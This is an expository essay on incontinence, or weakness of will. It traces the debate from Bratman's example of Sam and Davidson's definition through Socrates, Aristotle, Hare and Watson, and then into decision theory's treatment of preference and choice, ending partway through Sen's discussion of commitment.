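# Choosing against one's own best judgment: incontinence in philosophy, decision theory and artificial agents

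## What it means to choose against one's own judgment

In philosophy, incontinence means freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available action would be better all things considered, that is, in light of everything the agent takes to be relevant. The Greek name for it is *akrasia*, a lack of mastery over oneself, and most philosophers use "weakness of will" for the same thing. Plato's Socrates denied that it ever happens. Aristotle thought that passion can lead people to act against what they know. According to Tappolet's *Weakness of Will*, the subject began in ethics, with questions of blame, and has since moved to the philosophy of action, where incontinence is a test case for theories of how judgment, desire and action connect. Economists and decision theorists approach the same behavior with a theory on which agents choose whatever they rank highest.

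Later writers often return to an example that the philosopher Michael Bratman published in 1979. Late one night Sam, who is depressed, is sitting with a bottle of wine. Another glass would be pleasant and would make him feel better, but it would also give him a bad headache, and he needs to sleep before an important task the next day. Sam weighs all this and judges that it would be better to abstain. A friend stops by and asks how, with reasons like these, he can have concluded that drinking is best. Sam denies that he concluded this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes his reply: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

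### Cases that resemble Sam's

Nothing in the story suggests that Sam is moved by a craving he could not have resisted. If he were, he would be acting under compulsion rather than choosing freely, and it would be no mystery that his judgment had no effect. But people who give in to temptation often do not seem overpowered. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin wrote that we often succumb "with calm and even with finesse". In his example, he helps himself to two segments of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner where there is one segment for each guest, and he does not snatch them or wolf them down.

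Philosophers disagree about where compulsion begins. Gary Watson, whose argument Tappolet sets out, holds that neither weak nor compulsive agents can resist the desires they act on. In his view, the difference is that normal self-control would have been enough to resist the weak agent's desire, and the weak agent is to blame for not having developed that self-control. If Watson is right, Sam drinks intentionally but not freely.

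Sam might also have changed his mind. Perhaps he judged at ten o'clock that he should stop, but by eleven he thinks that one more drink is worth the headache. He would then be doing what he judges best at the time. Incontinence requires acting against a judgment one still holds, so it matters that Sam states his judgment while he drinks. Henden (2004), in *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will*, includes the same condition in an example. A guest at a late party goes through the reasons once more, judges that he should go home, and accepts another drink "without changing my mind".

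Finally, people constantly choose options that they judge worse in some respect, and there is nothing odd about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on weakness of will describes Julie, who picks the more expensive of two options, say a week in Paris over a week in Peoria, and Jimmy, who picks chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal that he knows is healthier. Both think the option they choose is better on the whole. Joseph does one thing while convinced that another is better all things considered, and only his choice is hard to understand. Sam's case is like Joseph's, because he judges that abstaining is better all things considered, not merely better for his health.

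### Davidson's definition

The definition that most of the modern debate starts from comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in an essay of 1970. An agent who does *b* acts incontinently exactly when:

- (a) the agent does *b* intentionally;
- (b) the agent believes that some alternative action *a* is open; and
- (c) the agent judges that *a* would be better than *b*, all things considered.

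Condition (a) excludes accidents and some mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* give two examples. A parent who has decided to leave the light off in a sleeping baby's room sneezes, and their arm hits the switch. A man who thinks it best not to send a valentine to Margery Morningstar sends one to Margery Eveningstar, unaware that they are the same woman. He sends Morningstar a valentine, but not intentionally under that description, so he is not incontinent.

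Condition (b) concerns only what the agent believes. Davidson also meant the action to be free and uncompelled, but he left this out of the definition. He also didn't specify when the agent must hold the better judgment. Alfred Mele uses the term "strict akratic action" for a free and intentional action against a better judgment that the agent holds when acting. Taken at face value, Sam's drinking is a strict akratic action.

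The judgment in condition (c) need not be moral, and can rest on concerns such as headaches and early mornings as well as duties. It need not be correct either. Someone who wrongly thinks it best to stay at home, and goes out anyway, satisfies the definition just as Sam does.

### Three claims in conflict

There is nothing contradictory in the definition. The trouble starts when it meets two further claims, both of which Davidson found persuasive. Bayne (2003), in *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will*, sets the three side by side as an apparently inconsistent triad. In slightly simplified wording:

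- **P1.** If an agent wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes that both are open, then the agent does *a* if it intentionally does either.
- **P2.** If an agent judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then the agent wants to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** Incontinent actions occur.

Let *a* be abstaining and *b* drinking. Sam judges that abstaining would be better, so by P2 he wants to abstain more than to drink. He believes he is free to do either, so by P1, if he intentionally does one of the two, he abstains. But he is intentionally drinking. Either Sam is not as Bratman describes him, or P1 or P2 is false, or some word has different meanings in the definition and the principles.

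Each of P1, P2 and P3 is hard to give up. Common experience supports P3. P1 seems close to a truism about wanting. If someone believes they could take either of two things and deliberately takes one, we naturally conclude that they did not want the other more. P2 is easier to doubt, but Bratman pointed out that if judgments of what is best had no essential tie to motivation, deliberating about what it would be best to do would be no closer to action than deliberating about what it would be chic to do. It would matter only to people who happened to care about doing what is best.

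The main positions differ in what they give up:

- Socrates, and in the twentieth century the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, reject P3, holding that people who can do what they genuinely judge best always do it.
- Davidson keeps all three claims by separating a judgment relative to the agent's reasons from an unconditional one, and Bratman uses Sam to argue that people act against the unconditional kind as well.
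- Mele and Michael Stocker reject P2, because how strongly people want something can be out of line with how highly they rate it.
- Watson reinterprets P3, accepting that people intentionally act against their judgment and denying that they do so freely.
- Richard Holton gives "weakness of will" a different meaning, the unreasonable abandoning of a resolution, and so moves the discussion away from the triad.

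The puzzle does not depend entirely on P2. Henden derives a similar contradiction without a premise about how strongly people want things. If someone does something intentionally, they intend to do it. On a common view, to intend it is to accept a conclusion that settles the question of what to do. And to accept such a conclusion, one might think, is to judge the action better than its alternatives. So Sam judges drinking better than abstaining. But he also judges abstaining better, and nobody can knowingly hold both judgments. Many philosophers deny that accepting such a conclusion involves judging the action better. On their view, the thought "I shall drink" settles the matter for Sam, and it is consistent with thinking that abstaining would be better. Henden suggests a smaller change, on which an agent can conclude that an action is worth doing without ranking it above the others.

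### Ranking, utility and choice

Decision theory, the formal study of how an agent's beliefs, values and choices should fit together, contains a close relative of P1. The theory starts from a set of options and a relation of preference between them. Write *a* ≽ *b* for "the agent prefers *a* to *b* or is indifferent between them". The standard theory places two conditions on this relation:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, *a* ≽ *b* or *b* ≽ *a*.
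- **Transitivity:** if *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*.

Someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries should prefer cherries to strawberries. This condition is called transitivity. A second condition, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that meets both conditions can rank all the options in a single order, possibly with ties.

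A utility function *u* assigns a number to each option, and it represents the ranking if *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*b*) exactly when *a* ≽ *b*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, imagines an agent, Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and ties on the same line. Any numbers that increase from lower lines to higher ones represent her ranking. If Sam ranks abstaining above one more glass, and one more glass above finishing the bottle, then 3, 2, 1 represents his ranking and so does 100, 7, 0, because only the order of the numbers matters. When outcomes are uncertain, decision theorists need numbers whose gaps are meaningful too. The rule is then to maximize expected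 utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total.

Utility in this sense is an option's position in a ranking, not a feeling or anything else that people choose options to get more of. Saying that Sam drinks because wine has greater utility for him only repeats that he ranks drinking higher, which he denies.

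To link the ranking to behavior, the theory also assumes that agents choose an option that no other outranks among those they believe to be available. Jill likes bread more than bananas, but if the shop has run out of bread she takes a banana. Economists call choosing this way maximizing utility. The assumption is nearly P1, with "ranks higher" in place of "wants more". P2 would then be the claim that the ranking that governs choice agrees with the agent's judgment of what is better. Sam judges it best to abstain but drinks, and no single ranking can contain both the order in his judgment and the order in his conduct. Which order the theory should record depends on whether a preference is a pattern of choice or a kind of judgment, and decision theorists disagree about that.

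### One moment or two

Most formal work on temptation concerns a different kind of case. Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, observes that philosophers often ask how judgment can prevail or fail at a given moment of choice, while decision theorists treat self-control as a problem about sequences of choices. In his model case, an agent resolves at *t*₁ to hold out for a large reward that will arrive at *t*₃, but a smaller reward is available at *t*₂. The large reward has the higher utility when the agent makes the plan, but by *t*₂ the smaller one temporarily does.

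Such reversals of preference are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) traces many of them to the extra weight that people and other animals give to present satisfaction. An agent prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are distant, but values the smaller one more as it gets closer, and eventually prefers it. For example, someone who always plans to save for retirement can prefer, each time a contribution is due, to spend the money on one last indulgence. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma, 2017) describes a lower-stakes case in which a person plans to stream a single episode during a coffee break but, once it is over, prefers to watch another.

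If judgment changes along with preference, nobody in these stories is incontinent. The saver who spends chooses the option ranked highest at that moment. As Bermúdez notes, only present utilities count on the classical theory, so what the agent thought last month has no weight unless it survives in the current ranking. P1 and P2 can both hold at every instant, and any complaint has to be about how the choices fit together over time. Sam's problem, by contrast, occurs at a single time, and he would have it even if he had not thought about the wine before the bottle was open. The two problems can occur together, as when someone breaks a plan while still judging that it would be better to keep it.

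In practice, a brief enough change of mind looks just like acting against one's judgment. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, takes seriously the suggestion that people who seem to act against their judgment have changed it for as long as the temptation lasts, and that when they say they acted against it, they are reporting what they thought before and afterwards. He responds with the example of a divorce lawyer who knows salacious stories about a famous client. The lawyer knows that repeating them would be unfair to the client and could end a career, and has held back many times. At a party where everyone is gossiping, the lawyer tells one and immediately regrets it. If this were a change of mind, the lawyer would have given up a stable and well-founded judgment for recognizably bad reasons, with no new information, and taken it back moments later. That would be no less irrational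 than acting against the judgment, and it is a more complicated explanation.

This argument is about which description makes better sense of the lawyer, and it does not rule out that people sometimes revise their judgments this erratically. It is most convincing when the judgment is as settled as the lawyer's. Sam may have formed his only that evening, and the best evidence that he still holds it is that he affirms it while he drinks.

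## The view that nobody knowingly does what they judge worse

Socrates rejects P3, the claim that incontinent actions occur. If Socrates is right, Sam does not at that moment judge that abstaining would be better, whatever he tells his friend. Most people think they have been in Sam's position, so the denial needs a strong argument. The oldest argument for it is in Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation), where Socrates questions Protagoras, a famous professional teacher.

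### Overcome by pleasure

Socrates says that most people treat knowledge like a slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They claim they often know what is best and can do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates tries to show that this explanation is absurd given their own beliefs about good and bad.

Socrates first asks why most people call some pleasures bad. They can only answer that overindulging in food, drink and sex, though pleasant at the time, leads to disease and poverty, which are painful and rule out other pleasures. They likewise call military service and harsh medical treatment good, although these hurt, because health and safety follow. So they measure good and bad by pleasure and pain alone. Socrates invites them to take this back if they can name any other standard, and he and Protagoras agree that they cannot.

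If "pleasure" and "the good" are two names for one thing, either can replace the other. The claim that a man knowingly does what is bad because pleasure overcomes him then becomes the claim that he does it because the good overcomes him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this and asking whether the good was worth the bad. It cannot have been, or the man would have made no mistake, and a good that is not worth a bad must be smaller than it. "Being overcome by pleasure" therefore means accepting a larger bad in exchange for a smaller good. Someone who cared only about pleasure and saw both amounts correctly would have no reason to do that.

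Socrates considers the objection that the pleasure comes now and the pain later. He replies that they still differ only in how much pleasure or pain they contain, and that a practised weigher would put near and remote items on the same scales. He thinks people choose wrongly because near things look larger than distant ones. Suppose that another glass would give Sam 3 units of pleasure tonight and 8 units of pain tomorrow. If the distant 8 looks to him like 2, he will expect more pleasure than pain, and he will drink. He miscalculates because he lacks an art of measurement, which would correct for distance. Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is a form of ignorance. In Plato's account, he then extends the conclusion from knowledge to belief, saying that nobody who knows or even thinks that a better action is possible does the worse one if free to do the better.

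The argument depends heavily on a single standard of value. If the comfort of wine and a clear head are different kinds of good, Sam loses something by abstaining that a clear head does not replace, which would explain why the option he judges worse attracts him. The argument also assumes that people always pursue what they calculate to be the larger pleasure. Socrates' own comparison with eyesight gives a reason to doubt this. Someone who knows that a distant tower is taller than a nearby house may still see the house as larger, because measuring corrects the judgment but not the appearance. If pleasures attract people according to how large they look, a person could measure correctly and still choose the smaller one. Socrates says that the art of measurement would make the appearance ineffective, but he gives no separate argument for this. Psychologists have tested whether people's estimates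 shift before they give in.

### Knowledge that the agent does not use

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts", since incontinent people do not think, before they are tempted, that they ought to act as they later do. If ignorance explains their behavior, he asks what kind of ignorance it is and how it arises. He also rejects the suggestion that they act only against opinion, never against knowledge, because some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know. And if incontinent people had only weak convictions, we would sympathize with them for giving way, but we blame them.

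His own answer is that people can have knowledge without using it, as they do when they are asleep, mad or drunk. Anger and appetite alter the body, and he thinks that they put people in a similar condition. To show where the failure occurs, he uses what philosophers call a practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning that ends in action:

- Everything sweet ought to be tasted.
- This is sweet.
- So the agent, if able and not prevented, immediately tastes it.

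Suppose the agent accepts a general rule against tasting sweet things. Together with the thought "this is sweet", the rule should lead the agent to leave the food alone. But the agent also believes that everything sweet is pleasant, and has an appetite for it. Combined with the thought "this is sweet", this appetite leads the agent to eat. The agent still has the rule but does not apply it to the food on the table. Someone in this state may say "I shouldn't be eating this", but for Aristotle this does not prove that they are applying the rule, since drunk people can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles and actors speak lines they do not mean.

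Aristotle admits that this brings him back towards Socrates' view. He says that passion does not overcome knowledge in the full sense, but only knowledge that depends on perceiving the particular case. Tappolet concludes in *Self-control and Akrasia* that Aristotle seems to deny "clear-eyed" incontinence, in which the agent is fully aware of acting against a better judgment. Aristotle still does not excuse incontinent people, who act willingly, know what they are doing and why, and are likely to regret it afterwards. He compares them to a city that has good laws but does not use them, and wicked people to a city that uses bad laws.

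Aristotle's account fits some cases of incontinence better than others. He distinguishes impetuous people, who act on emotion without deliberating, from weak people, who deliberate and then fail to stand by their conclusion. Impetuous people may well never apply their rule to the case, but weak people have already done so, which makes it less clear what knowledge they could be failing to use. Berkich (2006), in *On Two Solutions to Akrasia*, argues that for Aristotle an incontinent agent must have reasoned out what is best. That reading leaves out impetuous people and makes weak people, whom the account explains less well, the central cases.

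Sam is weak in Aristotle's sense. Most of a bottle of wine may have dulled his understanding, but he can still answer his friend's questions and explain why abstaining would be better, which someone reciting memorized lines could not do. Tappolet mentions a related modern view from the philosopher Neil Levy, who holds that a person reaching for a third chocolate mousse believes in the background that she should not have it, but is not making that judgment at the time. This plausibly describes many people who take another dessert, but it could rule out incontinence altogether only if it were true of all of them, including those who are thinking "I shouldn't" as they pick up the spoon.

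### Judgments as commands

R. M. Hare's denial does not depend on any theory of pleasure or passion. He derives it from the meaning of words such as "ought" and "best", mainly in *The Language of Morals* (1952). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the derivation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The function of value judgments is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
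3. No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, of the form "Let me do *a*."
4. So "I ought to do *a*" entails "Let me do *a*."
5. Anyone who assents to a judgment must also assent to what it entails.
6. To assent sincerely to a command to oneself is to carry it out, if the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.
7. So anyone who is able to do *a* now, and does not, does not genuinely judge that they ought to.

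Hare considers step 6 a tautology. Sincerely accepting a statement means believing it, and in his view sincerely accepting a command to oneself means acting on it. On this view, people's choices prove what they value, rather than just being good evidence of it. If Sam could have abstained but drank, it follows that he judged drinking best. Economists who define preference by choice take a similar position.

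Hare explains apparent counterexamples in two ways. In some, the agent is unable to do what they think they ought to do. His example is Medea, from Greek legend, whose emotions he thinks left her literally helpless. In others, the agent uses "ought" in what Hare calls an inverted-commas sense, to report what most people, or the recognized authorities, would say. A guest who says "I really ought to go" and stays for another hour may only mean that good manners require leaving.

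Both things happen, but Hare's view requires one or the other to happen every time. J. L. Austin's diner is a problem for the first explanation because he gives in to temptation, calmly helping himself to two portions of dessert, without any sign of losing control of himself. The example appears in a footnote in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57), where Austin blames Plato, and Aristotle after him, for confusing giving in to temptation with losing control.

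The example is less effective against Hare's second explanation. Austin says only that the diner might "conceivably" be going against his principles, and Hare could reply that the diner knows what the college expects and does not care. A complete counterexample needs someone as composed as the diner and as sincere as Sam. Many people seem to fit this description, such as the teacher who keeps watching television while thinking that it really is time to grade papers. No irresistible force keeps the teacher on the couch, and the judgment need not report anyone else's opinion. Hare's only reason to insist that one of his explanations must apply is the derivation itself.

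Hare later became more flexible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he accepted in a 1992 article that different things go wrong in different cases. He thought the explanation might sometimes even involve something like Plato's division of the soul into parts, which Plato introduced to allow for conscious self-contradiction. If one part of Sam can accept a command that another part refuses, Sam's statement to his friend may be sincere after all.

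### Hare's dilemma

Hare also argues, against his critics, that if value judgments do not entail commands, they have no special connection with action. Thinking an action best and not doing it would then be no odder than thinking a stone the roundest nearby and picking up a different one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a choice between extreme internalism, which holds that an agent who judges an action best will necessarily do it if able, and extreme externalism, which holds that such a judgment has no more connection with action than any other. Extreme externalism is hard to accept because it cannot explain why Joseph's choice is puzzling when Julie's and Jimmy's are not. It also faces Bratman's objection about deliberating over what would be chic.

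However, there are positions in between. Hare's second step moves from *guiding* conduct to *entailing* an answer about what to do, which is a stronger connection. A doctor's advice is meant to guide patients, but they often ignore it. Hare sometimes describes the connection in weaker terms, but as the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry point out, his conclusions follow only if he means entailment.

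Tappolet discusses a weaker connection between judgment and motivation, proposed by the philosopher Michael Smith. On his view, an agent who judges that she should do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This principle allows for a case like Sam's and explains why it is puzzling, since his judgment should have moved him and did not. By contrast, someone who judges a stone to be the roundest is not irrational for leaving it on the ground. The principle needs a further account of *why* it is irrational to ignore one's own judgment about what is best, but it is enough to show that Hare's two options are not the only ones.

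### Why didn't the agent resist?

Gary Watson's 1977 argument survives these objections, because he denies only that people act *freely* against their better judgment. Suppose Sam could have resisted the wine. Watson asks why Sam did not, and considers two answers.

The first answer is that Sam chose not to resist. Watson replies that this choice would amount to a change in his original judgment. Sam would then be reckless, someone who thinks the drink is worth the headache. The second answer is that he did not try hard enough. But if he thought the effort was not worth making, he has again changed his mind, and if he misjudged how much effort he needed, he made a different kind of mistake. Watson concludes that Sam was no more able to resist than a compulsive drinker would have been.

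On this view, the calm and politeness of Austin's diner do not show that he could have refrained. Tappolet borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeanette Kennett between the capacity to do what one intends, which the diner obviously has, and the capacity to keep one's actions in line with one's deeper commitments. Watson doubts only that weak agents have the second capacity when they act.

Watson's reply to the first answer is the most doubtful part of the argument. He assumes that choosing not to resist means judging it better not to resist. But if people can choose to drink while judging it worse, they can also choose not to resist while judging that worse. Only someone who already believes that free choice follows judgment has to accept his reply.

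Sarah Buss (1997) offers some support for that belief. She argues that nobody can force people to adopt one goal while they still prefer to pursue another. A threat, for example, can make people hand over their money only by giving them a reason to prefer handing it over. If preferring an option amounts to judging it better, then nobody freely and intentionally acts against their judgment. But Tappolet observes that such a close link between preferring and judging is controversial.

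Other critics try to restore the distinction between weakness and compulsion. Smith holds that weak people have the capacity to bring their desires into line with their judgment but fail to exercise it, while compulsive people lack the capacity. Accountants who can add sometimes get a sum wrong, and we do not conclude that they were unable to get it right. Watson could still ask why Sam did not exercise his capacity, but Sam need not have chosen not to, just as the accountant did not choose to make the error. *Weakness and compulsion*, a direct reply to Watson, defends the common view that compulsive agents cannot choose what they do and so cannot control their behavior by choosing. If so, it matters whether Sam would have put the glass down if he had chosen to, and nothing in his story suggests that he would not have.

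These replies work best when the agent's desires do not conflict too sharply with their judgment. Sam, for example, quite likes the idea of another drink, although he thinks it is a bad idea. It is harder to believe that people act freely when they are horrified by what they are doing. Philosophers who attribute incontinence to strong desires that judgment does not control still have to explain how incontinent people differ from compulsive ones.

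## How decision theory ties preference to choice

Decision theorists generally accept that agents choose what they prefer, but they mean different things by it. Some treat it as a definition, so an agent's preferences are whatever its choices show, and nobody can choose against them. On this reading, Sam prefers drinking, whatever he tells his friend about abstaining. Others treat it as a description of how people behave, which can be roughly true and still have exceptions, and Sam may be one of them. Still others treat it as a norm, which agents can break, as Sam may be doing.

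### Preference as choice

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer behavior on choices alone. Economists had first explained purchases by the amount of pleasure that goods give, and later replaced amounts of pleasure with rankings. Samuelson wanted to do without rankings too, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". As Guala explains in *Preferences*, Samuelson showed that the standard analysis of consumer demand needs only a simple restriction on choices, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

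The axiom compares an agent's choices from different sets of options. Write *C*(*A*) for the options that the agent is willing to choose from a set *A*. The axiom then requires the following:

- If *x* and *y* are both in *A*, and *x* is in *C*(*A*), then for every set *B* that contains *x*: if *y* is in *C*(*B*), so is *x*.

In other words, an agent who has chosen *x* when *y* was available must not choose *y* and reject *x* on another occasion when both are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a visitor who breaks this rule. Given a choice between staying at a friend's house for tea and going home, the visitor stays. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home:

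- *C*({tea, home}) = {tea}
- *C*({tea, home, cocaine}) = {home}

The first choice requires ranking tea above home, and the second requires ranking home above tea, so no single ranking of the three options produces both. But if an agent's choices from every set of a few options satisfy the axiom, some complete and transitive ranking fits them all. On the behavioral definition, the agent's preferences are that ranking, which summarizes the choices without explaining them.

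Sam takes another glass when the alternative is nothing, so on this definition he prefers drinking. If he does this every night, his choices satisfy the axiom, even if he always thinks it would be better to stop. The visitor violates the axiom without being incontinent, because the offer of cocaine is a reason to reconsider staying and the visitor presumably judges it best to leave. Testing whether choices are consistent with one another therefore cannot show whether they agree with the agent's judgment.

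Economists can accept the definition without denying that incontinence occurs. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, argues that they cannot allow for it, because they assume that people do what is best for them. But this assumption goes beyond the definition, which implies only that Sam prefers drinking. To conclude that drinking is best for him, or that he thinks so, we would also need to assume that people prefer what is best for them or what they think is best. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman points out that people can prefer something without believing that it is better for them. For example, a voter can prefer that one party win the Senate while believing that the other would serve her own interests better.

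Without the further premise, the definition is compatible with everything Sam says. It only means that his judgment that abstaining would be better does not count as a "preference". Hare's view is stronger, because he thinks that Sam's drinking shows what Sam *judges* best. An economist can define preference by choice and remain neutral about Sam's judgment, but the theory then does not address the conflict between that judgment and his choice.

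### What choices leave out

The definition also has trouble accounting for beliefs. Guala imagines two men who both go to a restaurant called Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather eat at Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences. We can infer either their preferences or their beliefs from their choices only if we already know the other.

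Davidson's definition of incontinence also depends on the agent's beliefs. If Sam thinks his glass contains grape juice, he does not drink wine intentionally, although someone watching him would see no difference. An observer also could not tell from his movements whether he believes he could abstain. So a purely behavioral theory would have difficulty with the first two conditions of the definition as well as the condition about judgment.

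The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts part of this criticism. Her paper *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) argues that economists need to mention mental states when they describe an agent's options, but can still identify preferences with choices among those options. Tony chose from the restaurants he believed to be open, which did not include Pizza Vesuvio, so his choice does not reveal a preference for Bella Napoli over Vesuvio.

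Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, because only one of them could have gone to Vesuvio instead of Bella Napoli. Nobody can see this difference by watching them walk in, so the theory loses the observability that made it attractive. He adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter cares who wins an election but chooses only how to vote, and the preference about winners explains the vote. Players in a game likewise need preferences among outcomes that depend on another player's move.

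Hausman argues that appealing to what agents *would* choose if they could attributes to them a present disposition to choose in a certain way if they come to have certain beliefs, which he counts as a mental preference. Hypothetical choices also give no single answer about Sam. If asked at noon to settle what he will do that night, he might choose to abstain, but at eleven, with the bottle open, he chooses to drink. A theory of choice can record both facts, but neither identifies what he judges best at eleven.

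According to Guala, many economists hold the weaker view that choices are evidence of preferences but not identical to them. On that view, Sam's drinking is evidence that he prefers to drink, and his reply to his friend may be evidence against it. Economists who take this view need an account of what preferences are.

### Hausman's total evaluations

Hausman's account is that economists treat preferences as *total subjective comparative evaluations*, even when they say otherwise. They are comparative because they rank options, and subjective because they rank the options as the agent understands them. They are total because they take in everything that influences choice apart from beliefs and constraints. He finds five assumptions about preference in the way economists explain behavior, starting with the two familiar conditions on a ranking:

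1. **Completeness.**
2. **Transitivity.**
3. **Context independence:** whether the agent prefers *x* to *y* does not change with the context or with the other options available.
4. **Stability:** preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist wants to explain.
5. **Choice determination:** an agent who knows which options are available never chooses one while preferring another, and an agent who knows of an available option that they prefer to all others chooses it.

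Economists usually list only the first two as axioms, but Hausman thinks they rely on all five. The visitor who leaves when cocaine is on offer appears to violate the third, and a saver whose preferences reverse as payday approaches violates the fourth. Neither assumption has anything to do with Sam, whose problem involves one pair of options at one moment.

The fifth assumption, choice determination, rules out a case like Sam's if his preferences are his judgments about what is better. It then combines P1 and P2 from the original triad, and we have to give up P3. An economist who keeps the assumption has to say either that Sam does not prefer abstaining or that he does not know abstaining is available.

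But it is unclear whether Hausman's preferences are judgments in this sense. He says that a total ranking reflects both every factor that influences choice and everything the agent finds relevant. These are usually the same, but in Sam's case they differ because the wine attracts him more strongly than he thinks it should. The fifth assumption is true of Sam if his ranking weights each factor by how strongly it actually moves him, which puts drinking first, but false if it gives each factor the weight he thinks it deserves, which puts abstaining first.

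In *What Preferences Really Are*, the economist and philosopher Erik Angner (2018) rejects the claim that preferences in economics are judgments that one thing is better than another, all things considered. He also denies that economists need an explicit definition of preference. According to Hausman, one of Angner's objections is that cognitive science has refuted the idea that people make such demanding overall comparisons.

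Hausman replied in 2024 that he had never meant to suggest that people do this. In his view, nobody could produce a complete and transitive ranking of everything they might choose, and economists only assume one as an idealization. He calls preferences evaluations only in the sense that they are rankings that influence choice. A total ranking may be ill-considered or rest partly on a whim.

This answers Angner's objection about mental effort, but it also makes preferences less like judgments of what is best. If a preference can be a whim, Sam can prefer drinking in Hausman's sense while judging that it would be better to abstain. The fifth assumption then rules out choosing against one's preferences, but not against one's judgment.

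Hausman treats all five assumptions as tendencies or approximations rather than universal truths. For example, people sometimes settle for a good enough option when they know of a better one. The assumptions may fit someone choosing from a short list of cars quite well. But he thinks that they are a poor guide to deliberation, and that the standard model is little help in understanding how desire, intention and self-command interact. So even if Sam's preferences are his judgments, Sam is a counterexample only to the claim that the model fits everyone. Economists have since built models that represent temptation explicitly.

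### Choosing what one prefers as a norm

The philosopher Richard Bradley uses decision theory to say how people should choose. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), he interprets preferences as all-things-considered judgments that one prospect is more desirable than another. Thoma calls the resulting view judgementalism, and finds three claims in it:

- Preferences are all-things-considered judgments of relative desirability.
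- These judgments, together with judgments about what is more likely, come before any numbers for utility or probability.
- Only preferences directly place rational constraints on choice.

Bradley's Choice Principle connects preference to choice by requiring agents to choose one of the options they most prefer. Sam prefers abstaining because he judges it more desirable, so he breaks the rule by drinking. The theory can therefore describe incontinence as Davidson defined it, and classifies it as irrational.

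The mathematics is the same as before, but the numbers have a different source. If they come from Sam's judgments, with 3 for abstaining and 2 for another glass, he fails to maximize utility when he drinks it. If they came from his conduct, the glass would get the 3, and the same choice would maximize utility.

Bradley's main reason for this interpretation is that decision theory should help people who are deliberating. They try to work out which option is actually better, rather than merely looking inward to see which desire is strongest, and they may get it wrong. Bradley thinks they can still be rational, because the most we can ask is that they make consistent judgments and act on them. He also argues that conditions of rational consistency apply to mental states and judgments rather than to choices.

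At one point he adds that a preference must also show itself in a disposition to choose. Someone can be disposed to follow their judgment and still fail to do so tonight, just as a fragile vase can survive a fall. The added condition therefore doesn't require the agent to act on a judgment every time for it to count as a preference. If it did, nobody could break the Choice Principle, and Sam would once again prefer drinking.

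Thoma criticizes judgementalism on different grounds. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that what rationality requires of people depends only on their own mental states, but she argues that all-things-considered judgments are not the only mental states that matter. Suppose someone has beliefs about the weather and thinks rain is highly relevant to whether to take an umbrella, but leaves rain out when setting up the decision. They might reach a consistent judgment and act on it, and still choose irrationally.

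In Thoma's second example, a buyer finds every relevant property of one boat very desirable and every relevant property of the other very undesirable, but somehow judges the second boat better all things considered. According to the Choice Principle, the buyer should choose the second boat. Thoma disagrees, because an all-things-considered judgment is meant to sum up the agent's reasons, and adding them up wrongly does not create a new reason. She thinks the buyer should choose the first boat, whether or not they correct the judgment beforehand.

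A judgementalist could reply that, in a limited sense, people ought to act on whatever judgment they have made, even a mistaken one. Thoma sees no need for a second "ought" that conflicts with what the agent rationally ought to do. She proposes that preferences in a theory of rational choice should follow what the agent's own reasons support, which is what the agent would conclude by weighing them correctly.

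In most versions of Sam's story, Thoma's proposal also implies that he drinks against his preference, since his reasons seem to support abstaining. But suppose he has overlooked something he cares about deeply, such as a promise to drink a toast with his friend that night, and that considering it would have led him to judge drinking better. If he drank, he would still be incontinent by Davidson's definition, because he would be acting against the judgment he has, but he would be choosing what he prefers in Thoma's sense. On her view, he would have made a mistake in his reasoning but not in his choice.

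### Rankings of rankings

The economist Amartya Sen questioned the link between preference and choice for a different reason. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that people sometimes choose out of commitment, knowingly taking an option that is worse for their own welfare than another available to them. He called such choices counterpreferential. In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one," he says, and the second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about. The first boy's annoyance suggests that he wanted the large apple, although he would have chosen the small one.

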